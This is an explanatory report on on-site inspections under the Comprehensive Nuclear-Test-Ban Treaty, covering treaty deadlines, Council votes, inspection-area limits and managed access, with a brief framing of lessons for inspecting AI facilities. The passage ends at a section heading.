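# On-site inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty: the procedure, the field exercises and their lessons for inspecting AI facilities

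## What is an on-site inspection under the test-ban treaty, and why has there never been one?

States that join the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) promise not to carry out nuclear explosions, whether to test a weapon or for any other purpose. An on-site inspection is the most intrusive way of checking that promise. An international team travels at short notice to a place where a state suspects a nuclear explosion, searches a defined area and reports what it finds. No such inspection has ever taken place, because states can request one only after the treaty enters into force. Thirty years after the treaty opened for signature, nine of the states whose ratification it needs have still not ratified it.

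The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 outlawed nuclear tests above ground, under water and in space, but the nuclear powers went on testing underground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans underground tests too. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that negotiators worked on this full ban in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus, but the talks ended on 9 August 1996 without unanimity. The United Nations General Assembly then adopted the text by a vote on 10 September 1996, an unusual route for a disarmament treaty.

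### What the treaty bans and how states would check

Article I of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (CTBTO, 2022) commits each member "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Members must also prevent such explosions anywhere under their control, and must not encourage or take part in them elsewhere. The article sets no minimum yield (the energy of an explosion, measured in tonnes of TNT). A group of senior figures who advise the treaty's organization stressed in a statement (CTBTO, 2019) that all signatories share this "zero-yield" reading.

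Article IV provides four elements of verification: a monitoring system, consultation and clarification, on-site inspections, and confidence-building measures.

The International Monitoring System is a worldwide network of stations. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air, and radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases. The plan is for 337 facilities, including laboratories, and 307 were certified as of July 2026 (CTBTO, 2026). Host states own and operate the stations. The data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna, and every member has an equal right to the raw and processed data.

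Under the treaty's consultation and clarification procedure, a state that worries about an event may put a question directly to the state concerned, which must answer within 48 hours. It may also ask through the Executive Council, the 51-member body that would decide on inspections. The Council has 24 hours to pass the question on, the other state has 48 hours to answer, and the Council has another 24 hours to return the answer, so the exchange takes four days at most. Under Article IV, states should try this first whenever possible, but they may request an inspection without having done so.

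The sole purpose of an on-site inspection is to clarify whether a nuclear explosion has taken place in breach of the treaty and, as far as possible, to gather facts that might identify the violator. Any member state may request one on another member's territory or in an area that no state controls, such as the high seas. The request must be based on data from the monitoring system, on information that a state has lawfully gathered with its own satellites and sensors ("national technical means"), or on both. At least 30 members of the Executive Council must vote for the inspection. The inspectors report facts, and the Council then considers whether anyone has broken the treaty.

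Confidence-building measures deal mainly with large chemical explosions, such as mine blasts, because analysts might misread their signals as a nuclear test. Members agree to help clear up such misreadings and calibrate the monitoring stations.

### Why the treaty is not in force

The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes these as states with nuclear weapons or the potential to make them. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, out of 196 states that could join, but nine Annex 2 states had still not ratified.

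The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* listed the nine states in August 2026. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023.

The US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratification in 1999, and Russia cited the American failure to ratify when it withdrew its own ratification in November 2023, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organization, told reporters in April 2026 that China, Russia and the United States should find a way to ratify together, AP reported. Even if they did, six other states would still have to ratify before the treaty could enter into force.

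Signing the treaty has some legal force even without ratification. The Arms Control Association points out that Russia, as a signatory, must still not act against the treaty's object and purpose, and the same duty binds the United States and China. Whether signing restrains these countries politically is less certain. Late in 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia's deputy foreign minister replied that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first.

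The permanent organization cannot start work until the treaty is in force, but Article IV requires the verification system to be capable of doing its job on the day of entry into force. The signatories therefore set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna in November 1996 to build the system. Both bodies are usually called the CTBTO, and Floyd is executive secretary of the Commission.

This arrangement works well for the monitoring network. The stations already send data to Vienna, and the signatories have access to it. Russia's revocation did not interrupt this. In *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, a Russian-language interview of November 2026, Floyd told Chernenko that all 32 facilities on Russian soil are complete and that Russia keeps its stations running. The last of the 32 received its certificate after the revocation.

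Inspections, by contrast, depend on legal powers as well as equipment. There is no Executive Council to approve a request, and no state yet has a duty to let a team in. There are also no inspectors, because only citizens of states that are parties to a treaty in force may hold the post. Until the treaty enters into force, the Commission can write manuals, buy instruments, train people and simulate inspections.

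### What remote monitoring can and cannot settle

In the November 2026 interview, Floyd said the network can detect a nuclear explosion of about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent or larger anywhere on Earth. Its designers had aimed for a threshold of 1,000 tonnes. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15,000 tonnes. The network has detected all six tests that North Korea has declared, as CTBTO (2026) noted in a statement of 6 February.

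The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any yield, but the network cannot detect the smallest ones. Floyd expects its sensitivity to improve, partly because artificial intelligence already helps analysts pick weak signals out of the background. He told Chernenko, however, that it will never register yields near zero and was not designed to. Below the detection threshold, he said, the other three elements have to provide the confidence, with an inspection as the last resort.

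Inspections cannot yet fill that gap, because no state can request one until the treaty enters into force. Even then, an inspection area could cover at most 1,000 square kilometres, so somebody would already have to know roughly where to look. If the explosion was too small for the network to locate, the request would have to rest on one state's own intelligence, and that state would have to persuade 30 Council members to accept it.

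A state could also try to muffle a test by setting off the device inside a large underground chamber, which weakens the shock waves in the surrounding rock. This is called decoupling. A decoupled test looks smaller to a seismometer than it is, so the 500-tonne figure seems to be no guarantee against a state that does this. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off a chemical explosion underground to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear explosions (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment*, 2026). The aim was to get better at spotting the kind of test that China is alleged to conduct in secret, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026).

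### A dispute that an inspection could address

In February 2026 the US government accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nor, its test site in the west of the country. Floyd replied on 6 February that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this finding.

Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, then gave details of the alleged Chinese test, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. A station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres from Lop Nor, had measured an event of magnitude 2.75. Yeaw said the data did not fit an earthquake or mining blasts, and he saw very little possibility that the event was anything but a single explosion. He also said China had hidden it by decoupling. The Chinese embassy in Washington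 called the charge "entirely unfounded" and an attempt to fabricate excuses for resuming American tests.

In a second statement on 17 February, Floyd said the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on the morning of the alleged test (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said nobody could assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. The stations can therefore record shocks much weaker than the threshold, but analysts lack enough information at that level to identify them. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the seismologist Kitov (2026) set out the possibilities that remained after the official claim and the organization's first reply: an event hidden below the threshold, an event that the data centre had missed, or no event at all.

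An inspection could add a different kind of evidence to this dispute. Inspectors would look for the signs an underground nuclear explosion can leave, including radioactive gases seeping to the surface, aftershocks and a zone of disturbed rock. The treaty would also apply to both sides, because it cannot enter into force until China and the United States have ratified it.

An inspection now would have a much lower chance of finding evidence than one requested within days of the event, with the treaty in force. The accusation became public more than five years after the event. Argon-37, one of the gases inspectors would look for, loses half its activity about every five weeks, so no measurable amount would remain, and the aftershocks would have stopped long ago. Old tunnels and cavities last longer, but Lop Nor already has many from the tests that China conducted openly until 1996. The coordinates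 in the February statement also put the two events about 59 kilometres apart. A square inspection area of the maximum size measures less than 45 kilometres from corner to corner, so it could not include both.

For now the two governments have only diplomacy. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, described quiet talks between them in September. In October Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reported that officials had informally discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, and that Washington would be open to discussing visits to test sites as well. Any such visit would require an invitation from the host government.

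### Challenge inspections and their rehearsal

An on-site inspection under the treaty is a challenge inspection, which one state demands because it suspects another of a violation, rather than a routine visit to a declared site. Once the Executive Council has approved the request, the host (the "Inspected State Party" in the treaty) must admit the team, though it may shield secrets unrelated to the inspection. If the Council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it may make the requesting state pay for the preparations and suspend its right to request further inspections.

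Until the treaty is in force there are no real inspectors, so the Commission trains surrogate inspectors, experts nominated by signatory states. It tests single techniques and phases in small exercises, and at long intervals it holds an Integrated Field Exercise, a full-scale rehearsal of most phases of an inspection. CTBTO's 2009 brochure *On-site inspections* describes the first of these, held in Kazakhstan in 2008, as the first simulation of an entire inspection, from the launch in Vienna to the final reports. The second took place in Jordan in 2014.

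The third exercise runs from 10 October to 20 November 2026 in the Erongo Region of Namibia, with about 250 participants and about 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) quotes Oleg Rozhkov, who directs the on-site inspection division, as saying that these exercises are rare, with three in the organization's thirty years. Floyd told Chernenko that a group of experts wrote the scenario for Namibia and placed physical evidence in the field, without any nuclear material. One team plays the inspectors, and other participants play the host and the states that asked for the inspection.

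People designing agreements on advanced AI can learn from this case, since such an agreement might also need a way to check a suspected site at short notice against its owner's wishes. The test-ban inspection is a challenge inspection, and its large, documented rehearsals provide evidence of how long each step takes and what goes wrong.

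## How is an inspection launched, and how soon could inspectors start work?

If everyone involved uses all the time the treaty allows, inspectors start work nine days after a state asks for an inspection. Their first report is due 25 days after the Executive Council approves the request, so it may cover only about 20 days of fieldwork.

The deadlines are short because radioactive gases and aftershocks do not last. According to *Commentary on National Implementation Measures for On-site Inspections* (Tabassi, Lampalzer and colleagues, 2013), a legal guide from the Preparatory Commission, an expert group in the treaty negotiations also considered human traces time-critical because somebody could quickly hide or alter them.

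Section D of Article IV of the treaty sets the deadlines for the CTBTO's Council and staff. Part II of the Protocol, the detailed rules attached to the treaty, covers the inspection team's entry into the country and its work there.

### What the request must contain

The nine days start when the Executive Council receives the request. The requesting state sends it at the same time to the Director-General, who would head the organization's staff. The treaty sets no limit on how long after a suspected explosion a state may make the request. The nine days therefore do not include the time the state spends studying its data, or any time it spends asking the other government for an explanation.

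Under the Protocol, the request must contain:

- the estimated position, depth and time of the event, with margins of error;
- its probable environment, such as underground or under water;
- the state concerned, and the proposed boundaries of the inspection area on a map;
- all the data behind the request;
- the result of any earlier consultation, or the reason why there was none;
- the details of an observer, if the requesting state wants to send somebody to watch the inspection.

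The duty to hand over all the data could be awkward for a state that relies on its own satellites or sensors, because other governments would learn something about what that equipment can detect. Some negotiators did not want to admit such evidence at all. According to the US government's analysis of the treaty, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, they feared that the states with the best equipment would use it in a discriminatory way. The United States insisted on admitting the evidence, and its view prevailed.

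A state may have reasons to avoid formal consultation before it files a request. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) argues that states build confidence more easily in private, citing cases under the conventions on chemical and biological weapons in which formal consultation was very public and open to misuse. The test-ban treaty has a similar feature, because the Council must tell all other members about any request for clarification made through it, and about the answer. A state that puts its question directly to the other government may keep the exchange private.

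### Days 0 to 4: the notices and the vote

The Director-General must acknowledge the request within two hours and pass it to the accused state within six. The Director-General also asks that state for an explanation, which it must give within 72 hours. Meanwhile the staff check that the request is complete and help the requesting state to fill any gaps. Tabassi and colleagues note that this help does not restart the time limits. Within 24 hours the Director-General sends the request to the Council and to all other member states.

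The Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. If the Director-General takes the full six hours to forward the request and the accused state takes the full 72 hours to reply, the state's explanation arrives at hour 78. The Council then has 18 hours to study it and any further monitoring data.

Even 72 hours may be too short for some governments. Tabassi and colleagues point out that a state may need new legislation before its authorities can demand information from companies or release them from confidentiality duties. A state without such powers might miss the deadline even if it had nothing to hide.

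The requesting state may withdraw its request if the explanation satisfies it. Otherwise the Council votes. Both states may take part in the discussion without voting. Approval needs 30 votes, three fifths of the members, which negotiators chose as a compromise between a simple majority and two thirds. The three largest regional groups together hold 29 seats, so the votes must come from at least four of the six groups. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless that treaty's council votes to stop it.

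The staff start preparing as soon as the request meets the requirements, before the Council votes. The CTBTO plans to activate a support centre at its headquarters when a request comes in. If the Council does not approve the inspection, the staff stop preparing.

### Days 4 to 9: entry and travel

The team must arrive at the point of entry, the airport or port through which it enters the country, within six days of the request. If the Council uses all of its 96 hours, two days remain between the vote and the arrival deadline.

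In those two days the Director-General issues the mandate, the document that authorizes the inspection. It names the team members and the point of entry, and lists the equipment and planned activities. It also sets the boundaries of the inspection area, which may differ from those in the request. The Protocol requires the Director-General to consult the requesting state about the boundaries, but not the host.

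The Director-General must notify the host at least 24 hours before the team arrives, and the host must acknowledge this within 12 hours. According to the US analysis of the Protocol, a late acknowledgement does not postpone the arrival. The host also has 12 hours from the vote to accept or refuse the observer, and the inspection report must record a refusal.

At the point of entry, the team leader hands over the mandate and a first inspection plan. The host briefs the team on the terrain, safety, confidentiality and logistics, and the team adjusts its plan. The host may also check the equipment, and must get it and the team to the inspection area within 36 hours of arrival, unless the two sides agree on another time. The team must begin work as soon as possible, and no later than 72 hours after arrival.

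According to the US analysis, the 36 hours include 24 for travel, because every state has to choose its points of entry so that a team can reach any possible inspection area from at least one of them within that time. The other 12 hours allow for the equipment check. The treaty does not oblige the team to wait for any of these periods to run out, so work can start well before day 9 if the host is quick.

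The 36-hour limit could still be disputed. The Protocol provides for the equipment check and the opening presentation "without prejudice to" this limit. According to the US analysis, the phrase means that the equipment check must fit inside the 36 hours, but for the presentation it means that the time the team leader takes to present the mandate and plan does not count towards them. A host could try to use the second reading to gain some hours, but it could not delay the start of work beyond 72 hours after arrival without breaking the treaty.

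### What depends on the host

CTBTO's *On-site inspection* stresses that the host country may not refuse an approved inspection. But the team cannot land, clear customs or drive to the site unless the country's officials cooperate.

The treaty settles much of this in advance. Within 30 days of joining (or of the treaty's entry into force, if that is later), each state must name its points of entry and supply a standing diplomatic clearance number that lets the organization's chartered aircraft enter its airspace. A change to the points of entry takes effect only after 30 days. States may object to individual inspectors on the organization's list, but an objection to somebody they have already accepted also takes 30 days to take effect. Once a state has received notice of an inspection, it may not seek to remove anybody named in the mandate. A host therefore cannot use any of these rights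 to slow an inspection that is already on its way.

Other steps happen only during the inspection itself:

- **Visas.** The host must issue them within 48 hours of an application, or immediately when the team arrives. Inspectors who applied only after a vote at the 96-hour limit could still be waiting on day 6, and the host would then have to issue the visas at the airport.
- **Flight clearance.** The organization files a flight plan at least six hours before a chartered aircraft leaves its last stop outside the host's airspace. The host must approve the plan at least three hours before departure. For a military aircraft the organization must ask for separate permission, and the Protocol sets the host no deadline for granting it.
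- **Equipment checks.** The host may exclude equipment that is not in the mandate, or that lacks the organization's approval and certification. On the US reading it may not turn away anything that meets these conditions.

Experience with the chemical weapons ban suggests that some states may not make the necessary arrangements in advance. Tabassi and colleagues report that in September 2011 the organization that verifies the ban still lacked clearance information from 96 of its member states, although a few countries do not require a clearance number. They also warn that national rules on health, safety or the environment may delay equipment at the border or prevent its use. If the inspection area includes private land, officials may need a court order to let the team in, so the guide suggests a simplified procedure for obtaining one.

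Neither Section D nor the Protocol provides for pausing the deadlines if the host is late. The 25-day deadline for the progress report and the 60-day limit on the whole inspection both run from the Council's approval, so each day the host wastes leaves the team one day less in the field. The team can ask for an extension, and its report must describe how well the host cooperated and how much access it gave. Tabassi and colleagues expect the Council to take that account seriously, and they regard an outright refusal as a breach of the treaty. Still, a host that had carried out a test might accept a report of poor cooperation if the delay kept inspectors from detecting radioactive gas.

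### The votes after work has begun

The team must send the Council a progress report within 25 days of the approval. The inspection then continues unless a majority of the Council votes within 72 hours to stop it. If it continues, the team may add more intrusive techniques.

The Protocol lets the team use the initial techniques for up to 25 days after approval, and the larger set once the Council has let the inspection continue. It has no explicit rule for the days between, while the Council is considering the team's report. The team could avoid this small gap by reporting early, since day 25 is only the latest date for the report, and would apparently also get the additional techniques sooner.

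The inspection may last up to 60 days from its approval. The team can request up to 70 more days if it considers them essential, and it must list the techniques it intends to use in that time. The treaty sets no deadline for this request, but the Council may take up to 72 hours to answer, so a team that asked after day 57 might reach the 60-day limit without a decision.

Drilling for radioactive samples always needs its own vote. The team may propose it at any point, including the first 25 days. Once the inspection passes the 25-day review, the team may also recommend ending it early.

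| Decision | Votes needed, of 51 | Time for the Council to decide | If the votes are lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the inspection | 30 in favour | 96 hours from the request | No inspection |
| Stop it after the progress report | 26 for stopping | 72 hours from the report | The inspection continues |
| Allow drilling | 26 in favour | 72 hours from the proposal | No drilling |
| Extend beyond 60 days | 26 in favour | 72 hours from the team's request | The inspection ends on time |
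| Overrule the team's advice to end early | 34 against ending | 72 hours from the advice | The inspection ends |

All these thresholds count the full membership, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against the motion. The host's friends on the Council can block the inspection at the start if 22 of the 51 members withhold their support, but they would need 26 votes to stop it after the progress report.

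### A timeline from the request to the last day

The table below assumes that everyone takes the maximum time at each step and that the Council grants the full extension.

| Day after the request | Event | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Council and the Director-General receive the request | |
| 1 | All member states have the request | Within 24 hours |
| 3 | The accused state gives its explanation | Within 72 hours of being asked |
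| 4 | The Council approves the inspection | Within 96 hours |
| 5 | The host receives notice of the team's arrival | At least 24 hours before arrival |
| 6 | The team reaches the point of entry | Within six days of the request |
| 7½ | The team reaches the inspection area | Within 36 hours of arrival |
| 9 | Work begins in the inspection area | Within 72 hours of arrival |
| 29 | The team sends its progress report | Within 25 days of approval |
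| 32 | The Council's time to stop the inspection runs out | Within 72 hours of the report |
| 64 | The inspection ends, unless the Council has extended it | 60 days from approval |
| 134 | Last possible day of an extended inspection | 130 days from approval |

The team has 20 days of fieldwork, from day 9 to day 29, before the progress report is due. A faster vote alone would shorten this period, because the arrival deadline runs from the request and the report deadline from the approval. If the Council voted on day 3 and the team still started work on day 9, the report would be due on day 28, after 19 days in the field. To gain time, the team would have to arrive sooner, or the host would have to move it to the area and give it access more quickly. With the report due on day 29, a team that began work as soon as it reached the area, on day 7½, would have 21½ days.

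A long inspection could also delay a second one elsewhere in the same country, because no state has to accept two inspections at once. If a second suspicious event happened too far away to fit into the first inspection area, the host could make a second team wait until the first had finished, which might take until day 134. Short-lived evidence of the second event could be gone by then.

When the work ends, the team has 24 hours to go through its preliminary findings with the host, and both sides sign the document recording them. The host's signature shows only that it has taken note of the contents. The team must then leave as soon as possible. From this point the treaty sets few deadlines. The host has 48 hours to comment on the draft report, but the team has no deadline for producing it, whereas Tabassi and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows 20 days. The Council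 also has no deadline for finishing its review of the report.

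## Where may inspectors go, and what may the host keep closed?

Under Part II of the Protocol, inspectors may search one continuous area of at most 1,000 square kilometres. Within that area, the host may close sites totalling up to 50 square kilometres and restrict entry to buildings. The host makes the final decision on access, but if it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means. How much a violator could hide under these rules depends largely on what inspectors can learn from outside a closed site.

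### The limits of the area

The inspection must take place where the suspected event occurred. No two points of the area may lie more than 50 kilometres apart. According to the US analysis of the Protocol, this limit prevents shapes such as a strip one kilometre wide and 1,000 kilometres long. At the full 1,000 square kilometres, a square area measures about 32 kilometres on each side, and the longest possible rectangle is about 45 kilometres by 22.

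The Director-General sets the boundaries in the mandate, and they seem to be final. If a later Council decision requires it, the Director-General may update the planned activities, the team members' names and the equipment list, but the Protocol does not list the boundaries among the things that may change. If aftershocks pointed to a spot two kilometres outside the area, the team could not go there. The requesting state would have to ask for a second inspection, and might have to wait for the first to end.

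An inspection area may cross a border, and the rules then apply to each state. It may also include a military base that one state runs on another's territory. The state that controls the base then has the host's duties, and the state where the base is located must help the team get there. If that second state has not joined the treaty, it may refuse, and the state that controls the base then has to show only that it took all necessary measures to get the team in. According to the US analysis, the negotiators generally meant this rule for government facilities such as bases, not for land that private companies own abroad.

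### Why 1,000 square kilometres?

The CTBTO attributes the size of the inspection area to uncertainty about where an event took place. The limit also sets a target for the monitoring stations, because a team may search the wrong area if the stations cannot locate an event to within 1,000 square kilometres.

Soon after the treaty opened for signature, that target often could not be met. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) found that the uncertainty in an event's location was commonly much greater than 1,000 square kilometres, even when many stations had recorded the event.

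Seismologists locate an event from the times at which its waves reach different stations. With a clear signal they can time an arrival to within a tenth of a second, and the waves travel at less than 6 kilometres per second near the surface, so timing errors alone would shift the estimated location by a few kilometres at most. Variation in the rock causes a larger error, because waves in the Earth's crust may travel 5 per cent faster or slower than seismologists assume, and in some regions the difference is larger. For a station 400 kilometres away, a 5 per cent error in speed puts the event 20 kilometres too near or too far.

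Using many stations on all sides of an event can average out some of these errors. Only a few stations detect a small event, so its location is less certain. The National Research Council also warned that all the estimates for a region may be shifted in the same direction, perhaps by a few tens of kilometres. A circular area of 1,000 square kilometres has a radius of just under 18 kilometres, so if the Director-General centred one on an estimate that was 20 kilometres off, the true site would lie outside it.

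Seismologists can locate an explosion much more accurately if they know exactly where an earlier one nearby took place. They used such a reference explosion to locate 20 others at Balapan, part of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and satellite photographs later showed the true positions. The estimated zones covered only 5 to 10 square kilometres each and should have contained the true positions 95 per cent of the time, but most fell outside. Zones of about 20 square kilometres, a fiftieth of the maximum inspection area, would have been large enough. Seismologists would have no reference explosion nearby if a state tested secretly at a new place.

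Methods have improved since the 1990s. Preliminary work on much of Eastern Asia, described in Ringdal (2002), suggested that corrections for regional rock could meet or beat the 1,000-square-kilometre goal. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) found that the ability to detect small tests had improved greatly over the previous decade, partly because analysts had begun routinely using waves recorded closer to the source. However, detecting an event is easier than locating it, so better detection does not show that a very small test would fall inside the inspection area.

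A larger inspection area would have reduced the risk of missing the site, but the host would have had to open more of its territory. Tabassi and colleagues see the treaty's provisions as an effort by the negotiators to protect the host against intrusion while still making inspections effective. The cap on the inspection area fits that description, although it means that an event whose location is poorly estimated may escape inspection.

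The size of the team also limits how much ground an inspection can cover. At most 40 members, including assistants such as interpreters, aircrew and technicians, may be in the host country at once, except during drilling, which may need more people. If 40 people spread out evenly over a full-size area, each would have 25 square kilometres to search, so the team has to narrow the area down quickly. No citizen of the host or of the requesting state may belong to the team.

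### What each side may do

Within the mandate, the team decides how the inspection will proceed and may change its plan along the way. The host may recommend changes at any time, and the team must consider them but does not have to adopt them all. According to the US analysis, there is no procedure for settling a dispute over whether the team's revised plan has met the host's comments.

The host must clarify anything ambiguous that the team asks about. The team may use only the techniques listed in the Protocol, and it may not seek or record information clearly unrelated to the inspection. If it collects such material by mistake, the team must return the material. Its report must include any data and explanations the host provides about the suspected event.

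The host must appoint somebody to liaise with the team, and its representatives may watch everything the inspectors do, as long as they do not cause delays. It also has extensive rights over what the team collects:

- It may examine all photographs, measurements and samples, and receive copies of the data.
- It may supply its own camera operator and keep the original photographs.
- It may withhold photographs, or parts of them, that show sensitive sites unrelated to the inspection.
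- It may keep a portion of every sample, take duplicates and be present when the team analyses samples on site.

These rights protect an innocent host against mistakes and false evidence, because its own scientists can check every result. They also let a guilty host see how close the inspectors are getting. The inspectors can still keep their reasoning private, because the host may not inspect their papers and correspondence, and they may write to headquarters in code.

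If the host accepts an observer representing the requesting state, that person may be a citizen of the requesting state or of another member state. The observer may also be a trained inspector from the organization's list, so an expert whose nationality bars them from the team could still attend as the observer. If several states made the request, they may send up to three observers in total.

An observer cannot direct the work but may make recommendations to the team throughout the inspection. The team must keep the observer informed of its findings, and the observer may contact the requesting state or its embassy at any time. The requesting state can therefore learn what inspectors have found long before the final report. This gives the host some reason to object to an observer, although it should normally accept one. A host that accepts an observer still controls where the observer may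 go.

### Managed access, rule by rule

Tabassi and colleagues define managed access as letting inspectors do some of their work while the host protects sensitive installations and unrelated confidential information. A host that closes a place completely must offer another way to show that it is complying. They note that the Chemical Weapons Convention and the International Atomic Energy Agency's model agreement for wider inspections contain similar rules.

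The mildest measure is shrouding, which means covering sensitive displays, stores or equipment before the inspectors arrive. The host may also restrict radiation measurements so that they show only whether the types and energies of radiation relevant to the inspection are present. A full measurement at a military nuclear plant might reveal which materials the plant handles. The host may restrict samples in the same way.

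Other rules depend on the kind of place and on whether the inspection is in its initial or continuation period. The initial period lasts until the Council reviews the progress report, and the continuation period follows.

| Place | Initial period | Continuation period |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground | Access, subject to shrouding and limits on measurements | The same |
| Buildings over a mine or large cavern with no other way in | Passage only, by a route the host chooses | Passage, and a search if the team shows that it needs one |
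| Other buildings | No entry | Entry if the team shows that it needs it; the host may set restrictions or, in exceptional cases, refuse |
| Restricted-access sites | Observation and measurement from the boundary; a few inspectors may enter if the team shows that they need to | The same, with more techniques |
| Airspace | Up to 12 hours of flight with binoculars and cameras; further flights only if the host agrees | The same; flights that the host agrees to may also map the magnetic field |

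The host may restrict flights over sensitive sites and, in exceptional cases, forbid them. In its briefing at the point of entry, it may also name places it considers irrelevant to the inspection. According to the US analysis, the host must still formally restrict access to these places if it wants to keep inspectors out.

A host formally closes a piece of land by declaring it a restricted-access site. Each site may cover at most 4 square kilometres, and all sites together at most 50, which is 5 per cent of a full-size inspection area. Sites must be at least 20 metres apart, so a host cannot join them into one large closed zone. Their boundaries must be clear and accessible, and the team may place equipment up to them and observe all open places inside from there.

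Because of the size limit, inspectors can usually get fairly close to any point in a closed site. In a square site of 4 square kilometres, no point is more than 1 kilometre from the boundary. In a circular site, which keeps inspectors farthest from the centre, the maximum is about 1.1 kilometres. A site against the edge of the inspection area could keep them farther away, because they may not work outside the area.

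The host does not have to declare its closed sites in advance. It must show the team leader a site's size and position only when the team seeks access to a place that includes it. The US analysis describes this as extra protection, because a host may never have to reveal where its sensitive places are. But the team cannot plan around the closed sites from the beginning.

### What the host owes in return

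A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the mandate by other means, and must consult the team about them. The treaty does not list these means, but a host might let its own technicians collect samples while inspectors watch from the boundary, or briefly remove a cover to show that a machine is too small to matter. The host may not use managed access to conceal a violation, and a dispute about one place must not delay work elsewhere.

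The inspection team must make every reasonable effort to do its work outside a restricted-access site before it asks to go in. It must then credibly show the host that it could not carry out the necessary activities from outside. If it succeeds, the host must admit some of the inspectors for specific tasks, and the two sides negotiate the details. The host may still shroud equipment unrelated to the inspection.

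Under this procedure, the host judges whether the team's case is credible. The Protocol also gives the host "the right to make the final decision regarding any access", although the host must take its treaty obligations into account. A team could argue that a good enough case for entry obliges the host to let somebody in. But according to the US analysis, a state may need to deny access in some exceptional cases to protect sensitive information or places.

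### A worked case: closed sites around the suspected point

Suppose a team has spent ten days in the field and traced faint aftershocks to one valley. When it asks to enter the valley, the host declares twelve restricted-access sites there. Each measures 2 kilometres by 2, and they form three rows of four with 20-metre gaps. Together the sites close 48 square kilometres, just within the limit, in a block of about 6 kilometres by 8. The suspected point lies in the middle of one of the sites.

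The inspectors can keep working in the rest of the area while they argue about the valley. They can also work all around the block and in the gaps. Seismometers there would record any further aftershocks from under the closed sites, because the waves travel through the rock. The team could use these records to locate the source of the aftershocks more precisely. It could also take soil gas samples 1 kilometre from the suspected point, and look for fresh tracks, cables or disturbed ground in the open parts of each site.

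If the inspection reaches the continuation period, the team may add techniques. It could send seismic waves into the ground from one side of a site and record them on the other to look for a cavity or a zone of broken rock. It could also map gravity and the magnetic field along the gaps.

Radioactive gas would be harder to find from outside. It may reach the surface through only a few cracks, so a sample taken 1 kilometre away could contain none even after a nuclear explosion. The team would therefore have good grounds to ask for entry. A narrow request, such as one for two inspectors to take one sampling device to a single spot above the aftershocks, would probably be the hardest to refuse.

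The host could still draw out the talks, because the Protocol sets no time limit for them. Meanwhile the gas decays and the date of the progress report gets closer. If the host refused access, the inspectors could not force their way in. Council approval to drill would not automatically open the site either, because drilling is also subject to managed access, according to the US analysis. The inspection report would record the refusal and any alternatives the host offered, and individual inspectors could attach differing observations.

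A former test site is an obvious place to suspect a new explosion, but it is also a likely place for other secret military work. A host that had not carried out a test might therefore have a legitimate reason to close the site, so the closure alone would not prove a violation.

### Protection for secrets, or room to obstruct?

Tabassi and colleagues consider the rules a "necessary balance" between an inspection's needs and the host's national security. One argument for this view is that an inspection request could be a way to spy. The accusing state has a say in the boundaries of the inspection area and may send an observer. Without managed access, a government could use a doubtful seismic signal to get a close look at a rival's military installations, which would give states with such installations a strong reason to stay out of the treaty. But the host can close only a small part of a full-size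 inspection area, and it must leave the boundaries of each closed site open to instruments.

The opposite view is that a violator needs to close only a small area, because it knows exactly where its explosion took place. The rules let it wait until the inspectors come close before closing that spot. It then judges whether their reasons for entering are good enough, and it can prolong the talks while the evidence fades. CTBTO says the host must provide full access to the inspection area, which is hard to reconcile with the host's right to make the final decision on access.

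How much a host could hide depends on the kind of evidence. Closing a site does little to stop seismometers from detecting aftershocks beneath it, and a large underground cavity might also be detectable from outside. Radioactive samples are easier to keep from inspectors, and they matter most because they can indicate that an explosion was nuclear. A host that closed the right 4 square kilometres could leave the inspectors with good evidence of an underground explosion but no proof that it was nuclear. The Council would then have to decide how much weight to give the refusal.

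## What do inspectors look for, and in what order?

Inspectors first look for aftershocks, radioactive gases and fresh marks on the ground, because this evidence fades quickly. Broken rock deep underground lasts much longer, so they can leave most of the instruments that search for it until the continuation period. Drilling comes last. This order helps only if the team finds the right few places within 1,000 square kilometres while there is still enough gas to detect.

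### What an underground explosion leaves behind

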